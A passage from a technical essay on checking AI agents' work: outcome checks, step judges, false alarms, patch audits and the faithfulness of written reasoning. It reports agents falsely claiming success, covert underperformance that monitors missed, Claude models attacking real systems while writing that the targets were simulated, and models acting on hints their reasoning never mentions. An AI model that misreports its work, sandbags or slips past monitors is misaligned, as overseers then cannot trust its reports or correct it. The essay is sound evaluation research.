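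Finding where a run went wrong takes a more detailed log than detecting that it failed. In *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026), models given reduced logs of faulty runs could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they correctly named the step where the trouble began in at most 0.5% of cases. With complete logs, they named it correctly in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. Removing only the record of the agent's decisions reduced every model's score to zero. A shop that keeps less detailed logs to save space may therefore know that refunds are going wrong without being able to find out why.

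### Sixty runs by a real agent

Mohammadi ran the 14-billion-parameter model as the agent 60 times without planting any faults, to see which ones would occur anyway. The eight rules and an outcome check detected faults in 13 runs. In all 13, the agent stopped early, mostly in cases it should have escalated.

Of the 13 faulty runs here, the judge that did not see the steps flagged 11, while the judge told to check each step flagged 6. But the first judge also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs, compared with 4 for the step judge. In the seven faulty runs that the step judge missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that read as if the issue had been resolved. The planted early stops had been easier to detect because the agent wrote in its reply that it was still looking into the matter.

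Thirteen faults are too few to rank the judges, and the same model was both agent and judge. The rules also can't detect when the agent uses the wrong tool or invents a promise, so it may have made some of those errors too. None of the agent's 60 replies matched the script's word for word, which makes the experiment a weaker guide to practice. An agent that skips a step may also write a different reply, which could give a judge something to notice, so detection is certain to be zero only when the reply is the same.

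### Six judges of clinical agents

A small model and one simulated shop are a narrow basis for general advice. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) repeated the paired design with agents that read health records and order tests, drugs and referrals. Ghafouri planted 416 faults in correct runs, covering eight types such as ordering for the wrong patient or multiplying a dose by ten. Six models with 8 to 120 billion parameters judged the results.

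These are the pooled figures for the instruction to examine each step:

| What the judges read | Δ, answer unchanged | Δ, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

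The judges again inevitably scored zero on faults that left the answer unchanged. More surprisingly, they also scored zero on faults that changed it. A wrong laboratory value looks as plausible as the right one, so a judge needs the record to tell them apart. When the refund desk stopped early, however, the reply itself showed that the work was unfinished. A fault must therefore change the text for a judge to detect it, but the judge may also need something to compare the text with.

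Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve overall results, and it reduced detection of wrongly reported values by 0.18. Ghafouri finds that these errors are the hardest to detect, much as invented promises were hard for the refund judge to detect. One possible reason is that an agent's confident account of a false value makes the value more believable.

As at the refund desk, most of the medication runs were scripted, which made them tidier than most real runs. The record system acknowledged orders without storing them, so the judges were assessing what an agent had asked for.

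### The end-state check falls between them

The design of Mohammadi's desk guarantees that an end-state check catches every fault that makes the refund or escalation wrong, misses all the others and raises no false alarms. The table compares this check with the original two judges. Each figure is the share of faults flagged minus the share of clean counterparts flagged.

| Fault | Judge reading only the reply | Check on the end state | Judge checking each step |
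|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Invented argument | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Skipped check | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ignored result | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Early stop | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Invented promise | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The end-state check catches 125 of the 300 faults (42%), and the step judge catches 257 (86%). Using both would catch 259, because the end-state check catches two early stops that the step judge missed. The percentages depend on the mix of faults, which were planted in equal numbers, so a shop with many wrong refunds and few wasted look-ups would see a much smaller gap between the two checks.

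The three checks don't form a strict ranking, because they examine different things. An invented promise never enters the database, so the judge given only the reply has a slight advantage in detecting it. A shop that cares about such promises needs to separately compare each claim in the reply with the tools' results. Mohammadi suggests that developers should not assume a judge of the steps will make this comparison, but did not test a separate check.

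The skipped eligibility check is the clearest example of what an end-state check misses. The end-state check passed half of those runs because the full refund happened to be correct. In Ghafouri's study, the benchmark's grader accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory test result before placing an order. The grader examines the orders, which were identical to those in the clean runs. Cao and colleagues found corrupt successes in customer service runs that the benchmark had passed for a similar reason.

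### Agents that report success when nothing happened

An end-state check is most useful when the agent's account is false. Suppose the refund agent tells the customer that $60 is on its way but never calls the refund tool. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term *false success* for cases like this, where the agent claims to have completed the task but the database shows that it hasn't. In one example, an airline agent said that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database showed neither.

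In a false success, the database comparison correctly fails the run, whereas in a masked fault the outcome check passes despite a faulty step. Advani looked for false successes only among runs that had failed this comparison, while Cao and colleagues looked for corrupt successes only among runs that had passed it, so no run can be in both groups. However, if the only outcome check is a judge reading the agent's reply, a false success may pass because the judge can't see that the refund is missing.

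Advani examined 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by models from eight families. Of the 1,730 that failed, 616 (36%) ended in a false success. A program classified the failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed", and a human reader agreed with it on 91.5% of a sample of 200. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often wrote out why an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

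False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state of the service, which may make it harder for an agent to claim a repair that didn't work. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one such domain and 15 cases.

Similar claims also occur when language models control robots. In *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of failed runs by Claude Code and 70.9% of those by Codex ended with a false claim that the task was finished. In most of these cases, the agent did not check the scene again before the claim.

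### Why judge models believed the claims

Advani asked five judge models to tell false successes from true ones in the τ²-bench transcripts, and measured their performance with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The best score was 0.64. Prompts that told the judges to go through the run turn by turn or to verify a list of criteria did not raise it, and neither did giving three of the judges the benchmark's full description of the task.

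The study's explanation is that the judges relied on confident language. They gave much lower failure scores to runs that ended in a claim of success than to runs in which the agent admitted failure. This is partly reasonable, since an admission is good evidence of failure. But confident language can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did poorly as a judge when the agent's last message was removed, scoring 0.64, compared with 0.58 when the message was included.

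The judges also failed on AppWorld, where agents use personal apps such as email and payments and report success or failure in a database field. Advani studied 1,879 failed runs by agents that sometimes admit failure, and the agents had reported success in 75.8% of them. The judges received only the list of calls, with no persuasive closing message. Their best score at telling false successes from admitted failures was 0.54. Including a reminder in the prompt that read-only calls can't complete a task that requires a change barely helped.

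A simple statistical classifier did much better. Trained on the wording of the τ²-bench runs, it scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. If a company's staff could review 10% of runs, those picked by the classifier would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for those picked by the best judge. But half of the classifier's picks would be false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.69 when it was moved between the airline and retail domains. It learns how agents in one setting tend to write when they are wrong, and doesn't check whether the agent's actions took place. For a refund, checking the database for the payment is simpler and more reliable.

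*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, to score τ²-bench conversations from 25 agent configurations. Opus 4.8 read the full transcript, including the tool calls, and rated whether the agent had followed the policy and resolved the task. Its ratings separated successes from failures with a score of 0.73. Of the conversations it accepted, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. A judge that saw neither the tool calls nor the task and rated only how satisfied a shopper would feel scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

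Human readers given the same information did no better. Three people rated 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcomes. Of the conversations they found satisfying, 57.5% had failed, nearly the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). Among the conversations with deliberately weakened agents, one that broke off in the middle of the task had the highest human rating.

The scores of 0.73 and 0.64 are not directly comparable, because Bodhwani and colleagues included every kind of failure, and many failures are easier to recognise than a false claim. Their two judging methods also differ in both what the judge reads and what it is asked, two factors that Mohammadi separated. In both studies, though, a judge that reads what the agent did can detect failures that do not appear in the conversation.

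Direct evidence of the end state may be better still. *RUIBench* gave a fresh judge only the final camera images, which the robot's agent had already had. The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. These figures are recall, so they need to be read alongside the rate at which the same judge rejects true claims. But they suggest that many agents already had evidence of failure when they claimed success.

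### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Coding benchmarks also check the end state, but less thoroughly than a database comparison does, because a wrong patch passes if no test uses an input that exposes the error.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model's patches passed the benchmark's hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. For each patch that passed, an auditing model then tried to write a new test that the agent's patch would fail and the developers' patch would pass. 58.2% of the 500 patches survived both the hidden tests and the audit.

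The audit overturned 134 of the 425 accepted patches, or 31.5%. Ma and colleagues report this as 26.8% of the accepted patches, but 26.8 is the percentage-point drop in the acceptance rate across all 500 tasks.

How many of the 134 are wrong depends on whether the developers' patch is the only acceptable solution. If an issue doesn't specify what should happen for an unusual input, two good programmers may handle it differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of such audits, describes an earlier tool, PatchDiff, that also looks for differences from the developers' patch. People who inspected 77 of the patches it had identified judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. So between 29% and 95% of the 77 were wrong. If that range also applied to the newer audit, between 9% and 30% of the accepted patches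 would be wrong. Nobody has shown that it does, but even 9% would matter for a benchmark on which leading models differ by a few points.

Other audits give different rates because they look for different things. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes coverage gaps, where the tests never run part of the code that the patch affects, from semantic blind spots, where the tests run the code but don't check the faulty behaviour. It uses mutation testing for semantic blind spots. A model writes wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and the researchers then generate tests to reject them. Wu and colleagues report that the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches, or about 20%.

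*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose tests require very little. The task asks for a new cache layer, which stores results so that a program can reuse them, but the tests check only how the cache handles errors. A patch passes if its read function always reports that it found nothing and its write function does nothing.

Adding tests can also make a benchmark worse. When engineers reviewed the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, they classed 34 as having insufficient tests, but 141 had tests that reject correct patches because they require something missing from the instructions. Dan and colleagues discarded almost all of the tasks with insufficient tests instead of writing more tests for them.

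Human reviewers reject more patches than the audits do, though partly for other reasons. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, after an adjustment for their inconsistency. The adjustment is large because they accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged. Some of the rejected AI patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only badly written. The tests were never meant to check style, so style problems don't count as errors they missed.

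When a wrong patch passes, the check has failed to reveal an error in the agent's finished work, although inside the patched program any of the testers' original conditions may have failed. The evaluator needs a better check on the finished patch. A step check could find that the agent never ran its code, but it wouldn't reveal which input the code handles wrongly.

A better check requires someone to state everything the patch should do. Ma and colleagues tried this with formal specifications, which describe the required behaviour precisely enough for a computer to prove that code meets it. When they gave Opus 4.8 a correct specification, the share of its patches that passed the hidden tests rose from 85.0% to 95.1%, and nearly all of the passing patches also had a valid proof. When the model had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications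 passed an audit, and those that failed most often did so because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

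## How reliable the step checks are

A step check can catch faults that an outcome check misses, but it judges each step separately, and any of those judgements can be wrong. Mohammadi's step judge raised no false alarms on clean scripted runs, but those runs were short. Coding agents often take 30 steps or more, so there are many more chances for false alarms.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a checker wrongly flags a correct step with probability a, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. By the formula given earlier for repeated tests, the probability of at least one false alarm in a clean run of n steps is

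1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a is 1% and the run has 50 steps, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

| Steps in a clean run | Flagged if a = 1% | Flagged if a = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

If 50 of every 1,000 runs were faulty and all had 50 steps, a checker with a 1% error rate per step would flag about 375 clean runs, even if it caught all 50 faulty ones.

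Checking fewer points reduces the problem. Five checks on sub-task results, each with the same 1% error rate, would flag only 4.9% of clean runs. This is another reason to check sub-task results rather than every step, provided those checks catch nearly as many faults.

The 39.5% figure assumes that false alarms are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A checker that misinterprets a refund rule may flag every step where the agent applies it, so its false alarms will cluster in certain runs. The average is half a false alarm per clean run however they are distributed, but the share of clean runs with a false alarm can range from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if the checker flags every step in those runs and none in the rest, and 50% if no run has more than one false alarm.

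Missed faults can cluster too. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that a coding agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. A checker therefore often has several chances to notice the same problem. But if it mistakes the toaster's delivery date for the kettle's, it will probably also accept the refund decision based on that date.

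A developer can avoid assuming that step scores are independent by using whole runs to set the alarm level. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measure how far the model's internal activity at each step is from its average in successful runs. They score each run by its most unusual step and set the alarm level so that 10% of known successful runs exceed it. About 10% of similar successful runs should then trigger an alarm, regardless of how their step scores are related.

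Naagarajan and Streif had only 64 successful runs in their main test for estimating how often the scores raise false alarms. About six of those runs lay above the alarm level, so the true rate could be quite different. The scores separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for counting the steps. Because most alarms are false when failures are rare, they recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first.

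### Trading missed faults for false alarms

Some differences between checkers do look like a trade-off. Rahman and colleagues asked six judge models whether long, human-labelled agent runs contained a mistake and, if so, where the first one was. These are the results for four judges on 306 faulty and 294 correct SWE-bench runs. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

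| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% |

The judges that caught more faulty runs also wrongly flagged more correct runs. The best judge depends on whether a missed fault is worse than an unnecessary review.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a faulty run is much easier than finding its first mistake. Part of their evidence is that the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had an F1 score of 88% on tasks in a computer terminal. F1 combines recall, the share of faulty runs that are flagged, with precision, the share of flagged runs that are faulty. But 541 of the 721 terminal runs were faulty, so a checker that flagged every run would score 86%. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about half of the correct runs.

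A better checking method can reduce both kinds of mistake. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that checks an agent's work against a written list of criteria. One model searches the log and the final state for evidence and makes specific claims, such as that a look-up returned $200. A separate check compares each claim with its source and rejects those that don't match. It would reject the $200 claim if the record showed $250. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

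In a test with 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, Sauron caught 97% of the planted faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. It also did better than two existing judges that could read the full log, so its advantage didn't come only from reading more of the log.

Sauron's false alarms could still add up on ordinary runs. In a separate test on 100 runs by a personal assistant agent, it checked 2,586 criteria, about 26 per run. It flagged 97% of the criteria that human graders had marked as unmet, and 94% of its flags matched the graders' marks. Since about 30% of the criteria were unmet, roughly 50 of its flags must have been false alarms, or one for every two runs. Someone also had to write the criteria for each task, and a shop would need to do the same for its own procedures.

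Comparing outcomes can reveal more than examining the steps. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI found a drop in completed work by comparing results on matched tasks, while its monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

### Twenty models as step checkers

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as step checkers on their 1,000 human-labelled runs. Each model read a complete run and labelled every step correct, neutral or wrong. They measured how often these labels matched the human ones, and how often the model identified the same first wrong step as the annotators. If a run had no wrong steps, the model had to label none as wrong.

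| Model | Step labels matched | First error matched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Gemini had the best average on both measures, and Llama 3.2-3B had the worst. Even Gemini was wrong about the first error in one run out of three. The step scores also make the models look better at checking than they are, because most steps are correct. Going by the benchmark's published statistics, a checker that approved every step would match about 63% of the labels. Eight of the 11 open models scored lower.

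Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of the best proprietary model and the best open one. Both labelled too many steps correct, and this bias was stronger in the open model, Qwen3-30B. A team using such a checker would miss more faults than the checker's overall accuracy suggests.

Neutral steps, which are reasonable attempts that achieve little, were the hardest to label. The two models most often mistook them for correct steps, but models also had trouble telling acceptable exploration from wasteful repetition. Repeating a search with the same words may be pointless, but searching thoroughly through several similar records may be necessary. Sometimes only the later steps show whether a step was exploration or waste. Some models also marked correct steps as wrong because they applied rules that weren't in the task.

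Longer runs were harder to check. On the longest quarter of runs in each benchmark, step accuracy fell by about 4 to 13 percentage points, and accuracy on the first error fell by about 11 to 22 points.

Training can make step checks more accurate. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the labelled runs, its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three small models without step labels, rewarding them only for correctly judging the final result. Their accuracy on the first error in Fan and colleagues' runs rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. These gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics, perhaps because an agent can fail by omitting something, in which case there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

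### Choosing among several runs

An imperfect step checker may still help choose the best of several attempts. Fan and colleagues tested this on a set of GAIA questions, with eight runs per question and five models as judges. The simplest method picked the first run that the judge predicted would succeed. Another picked the run with the highest share of steps labeled correct. A third used the step labels to choose among the runs predicted to succeed.

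The published percentages fit a set of 53 questions, which gives these numbers of correct answers:

| Judge | Outcome verdict only | Share of correct steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 19 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 30 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 30 | 29 | 31 |

Adding step scores to the outcome verdict improved all five judges' results, but only by one to eight questions. The share of correct steps alone worked better than the outcome verdict for the two Qwen judges and slightly worse for the other three. Taking the most common answer among the eight runs would have given 26 correct answers, and a perfect judge would have reached 41.

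The outcome-only method was also at a disadvantage because it took the first acceptable run, even if a later one looked much better. A judge that rated each run's chance of success, instead of just accepting or rejecting it, might have gained as much without step labels.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on step labels and then had it rate whole runs. Choosing the highest-rated run raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on steps may therefore help a model judge outcomes, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the step labels from the effect of the other training.

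### Finding the error in a long log

To repair an agent, a developer needs to know where a run went wrong. The best judge Rahman and colleagues tested located the first mistake exactly in 26.8% of faulty SWE-bench runs and 32.3% of faulty terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the runs in each group.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test of the same skill. It contains 148 logs from GAIA and SWE-bench tasks, in which people marked 841 errors. Each log is made up of spans, which record single pieces of activity such as a call to a model or a tool. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to identify both the span and the type of each error.

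Later results are far higher, mostly because of how researchers use the models. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), Madvil, Dym and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 reading a whole log at once with the same model in their company's evaluation system, which checks each span separately and also looks for patterns across the run.

| Share of reported errors that were right | Whole log at once | Company's system |
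|---|---|---|
| GAIA, location | 29% | 82% |
| GAIA, location and type | 15% | 62% |
| SWE-bench, location | 7% | 86% |
| SWE-bench, location and type | 1% | 64% |

These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many errors the system missed. A checker could score well by reporting only the most obvious errors. The two methods also differ in their instructions and how many times they call the model, so checking spans separately may not account for the whole improvement.

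False alarms also accumulate in Madvil and colleagues' system, because one failed span fails the whole run by default. The researchers acknowledge that a harmless formatting slip is worth recording but shouldn't necessarily count against the run.

Sanayei and colleagues report that Sauron beat TRAIL's original judge and another recent system on all three of the benchmark's measures. They define location accuracy as the share of marked spans that the checker finds, so their scores cannot be compared with the percentages in the table.

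The human labels are not entirely consistent either. In one log, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with the same kind of invalid input. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span in two steps and to the model's span in the next two. A checker that always assigned it to the model's span would be scored wrong on half of these errors.

A checker can also score well at locating errors because the labels follow a pattern. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the failed runs in their main collection ended with the agent giving up, and by convention the label went on that point. When the researchers replayed the runs, they found a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance. They therefore recommend reporting how much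 a checker improves on the best rule that doesn't read the run.

### Testing the checker itself

A developer can test a step checker on planted faults and their clean counterparts, as Mohammadi tested judges, but should finish the checker before seeing the faults. Otherwise, a good score may only show that the checker catches the faults the developer had in mind.

Xu and Tao show that a less demanding test of the checks can miss gaps in them. They began with 11 checks on the chat-window software described earlier. The correct version passed all 11, while a version with six kinds of defect failed eight, which many developers would take as evidence that the checks work. But when Xu and Tao removed only the code that ignores repeated events, the software still passed every check.

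Two other parts of the program had hidden the fault. One rejected the repeated events because their sequence numbers were old. The other stored each message under its own identifier, so saving the same message twice left only one copy. With these safeguards in place, the existing tests couldn't show whether the missing code mattered.

Xu and Tao added a twelfth check and then froze the set. An outside reader who knew the titles of the checks but not the test inputs then specified ten new mutants, and the checks caught five of them.

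One of the three surviving mutants that never made the state wrong ignored case when comparing chat session names. It always gave the right answer because no two names in the tests differed only in case. Catching it would have required a test with such a pair, since a stronger assertion would have had no error to detect.

Of the two that corrupted the record of past events, one stored only the most recent event to check for repeats. Its record was wrong from the second event onwards, but no test repeated an event after a different one had arrived. The developer could catch this error by adding such a test or a check that reads the record directly.

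The same distinction applies to a rule at the refund desk. Suppose the rule should require the agent to track the parcel containing the returned item, but mistakenly accepts tracking of any parcel. If every test order has only one parcel, the faulty rule always gives the right result. To expose the fault, the developer needs a test order in which the kettle and the toaster arrive in separate parcels.

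Xu and Tao repaired all five gaps by adding new inputs and left the assertions unchanged. Before writing the inputs, they recorded which mutant each one should expose, and all five predictions were correct. The enlarged set caught all ten mutants, but these were known faults, so the result doesn't measure how well the checks would catch new ones.

The original score of five out of ten isn't a general detection rate either. The outside reader chose faults that might get past the checks rather than a random sample of programmers' mistakes, and another reader might have chosen easier or harder ones. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the 95% interval would run from 19% to 81%. To estimate what share of its own agent's faults a checker would catch, a team would need a sample of that agent's real mistakes, including some from runs the checker had passed.

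## Where the comparison with software fails

Planted faults make agents look more like programs than they are, because the experimenter knows which step is wrong and has a clean run for comparison. When an agent makes its own mistakes, an evaluator usually doesn't know which step is wrong and has no clean run. This is one of six differences between agents and programs that affect how much of the theory from software testing applies to agents.

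### No corrected version to compare with

Jahangirova and colleagues could compare each Java program with its developers' corrected version. A run that an agent produces on its own has no corrected version, and an auditor who compares it step by step with a reference run will mark good steps as errors because they differ.

At Mohammadi's refund desk, the rule that required the procedure's exact order of steps flagged 27 of the 47 agent runs that had passed the other rules. A looser rule, which requires the procedure's calls in the right order but allows extra ones, still flags 17 of those 27. In these 17 runs, the agent escalated the case without checking eligibility. The shop can settle whether skipping that check is a fault by rewriting its procedure.

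Testers could reply that they seldom have a complete correct program to compare against either. Most assertions state something that must be true of every correct version, such as that a count is never negative. A rule for agents can work the same way. For example, "no refund before a delivery look-up for the same order" applies to every acceptable route and leaves the sequence of the other steps open. A bug can also have more than one correct fix. People who compared AI-written patches with the developers' own often could not decide whether a difference was a mistake.

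Another approach is to collect many correct runs. Sahoo and colleagues merged successful coding runs into a map of known solutions, but they required at least five passing runs per task, and 13 of their 60 tasks had too few. Those are presumably the hardest tasks, where an evaluator would most want to know whether a pass was lucky.

The comparison with software works well for planted faults because the clean counterpart serves the same purpose as the corrected program. When an agent makes its own mistake, an evaluator can show that a step broke a rule but usually can't show that the agent's state differs from the one correct state.

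### One pair of runs proves little

Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so in a single comparison of a faulty run with a clean one, either result may be luck. Suppose an agent passes 55% of its clean runs and 45% of its runs with a particular planted fault. The clean run will pass and the faulty one fail in about 30% of pairs (0.55 × 0.55), and the reverse will happen in about 20% (0.45 × 0.45). In the remaining half, both runs will pass or both will fail.

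To find out how many runs are enough, let p₁ and p₂ be the two pass rates and n the number of runs of each kind. The measured difference between the pass rates varies from one experiment to the next, with a standard error of

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

At the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter treats a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to reach that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting the true difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

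n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With pass rates of 55% and 45%, the number of runs needed of each kind is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01 ≈ 388. The experimenter needs about 390 clean runs and 390 faulty ones to have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point difference. A 20-point difference takes about 95 runs of each kind, and a 5-point difference about 1,560. Pass rates near 50% require the most runs, and telling 95% from 85% takes only about 140 of each kind.

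Turning off a model's random sampling doesn't guarantee repeatable results. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on newer software with sampling turned off, only 289 of its 400 verdicts stayed the same.

A single run can also make an agent look safer than it is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during simulated hacking exercises, because the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one incident, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, for up to ten actions each time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, it would take about 12 stretches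 for half of the runs to stop. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, some runs might never stop.

Software testers have also dealt with randomness by repeating their runs, as researchers who test neural networks do. Experimenters can need fewer runs if they pair a clean run with a faulty run of the same task. Many tasks are so easy or so hard for an agent that both runs give the same result, and pairing removes the variation caused by these differences in difficulty. In Gurram's experiment with wrong tool arguments, the two runs had different results in 333 of 1,085 pairs, or 31%. At that rate, about 230 pairs would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.

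Randomness makes a fault's effect hard to measure, but it interferes much less with detecting the fault. One log is enough to show that the agent skipped the carrier look-up in this run, but it can take hundreds of runs to show that skipping it lowers the pass rate.

### The written reasoning is not the whole state

A debugger can show the value of x that the next line of a program will use. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. A false sentence in that reasoning may not be an error in the agent's state, because much of the model's computation never appears in the text and the model may not use what it has written.

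*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the information in the prompt reaches the answer through the written text, and unfaithful if it bypasses the text. In the unfaithful case, a false sentence in the text does not affect the answer.

Models can take shortcuts that don't appear in their written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from 2025 in which Chen and colleagues put a hint about the answer into the prompt. Models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. The written reasoning can also omit useful information that is present inside the model. According to *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a simple classifier can detect from a model's internal activity whether a task needs a tool, even when the agent fails to call one. So if a refund agent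 skips the carrier look-up without comment, its log can't show whether the model had detected the need for it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues also measured how much each step of written reasoning affects the final answer. They stopped small Qwen3 models after each step of a math solution, had them finish from that point 50 times, and counted how often they reached the original final answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that there might be a mistake. The first passage was about the setup of the problem, and the probability of the final answer did not change. The second was about the coordinates of one point and identified a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

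Steps with a clear effect were fairly rare and hard to identify from the text. A model trained to pick them out did reasonably well on solutions with wrong answers but poorly on those with correct answers, which are the ones an outcome check passes. However, a step with no measured effect isn't necessarily useless, because removing it changes nothing if the model writing the solution can do the same work a few lines later.

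Planting errors in the reasoning gives a similar result. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps and invented facts into nine models' own solutions and let each model continue. The models usually still got the right answer. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting errors did. A programmer can rename every variable in a program without affecting its output, so written reasoning differs from program variables in this respect.

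The best opposing evidence comes from an experiment with agents in *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026). Two small models had to tidy a set of files by archiving the unlocked log files and leaving locked ones alone. Sometimes a message announced that a file's lock had changed without giving its new state, so the agent had to work out the state from the history.

Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the model's reasoning between them. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had the reasoning it had written for that history. When it had its reasoning from the unlocked version instead, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though the history still showed that the file was locked. In this task, then, wrong reasoning led directly to wrong actions.

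When the researchers changed only the statements about the lock in the model's reasoning, its decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The action seems to have followed the reasoning's conclusion and plan. Giving Qwen3-8B an accurate table of every file's lock, without any reasoning, only reduced the share of its attempts that broke the rule from 49% to 32%, compared with 6% when it reasoned for itself. The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, followed swapped reasoning in the simple case but hardly at all when the lock had changed in the meantime.

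The incidents Anthropic investigated show the same mixture in a much more capable model. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. In its reasoning, it clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet at only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the tool outputs one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems.

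Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its attack, with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. An explicit message that the host was on the public internet did stop the original attack. In July, Anthropic had reported that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model wrote.

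An evaluator can still use written reasoning as evidence of an error, but should not count every false sentence as an infected state. Tool arguments, saved notes and database entries are safer places to look for one, because other software or later steps read them. Where the reasoning matters, the evaluator can change a passage and run the agent again, as Mouseli and Moayedi did, to see whether anything depends on it.

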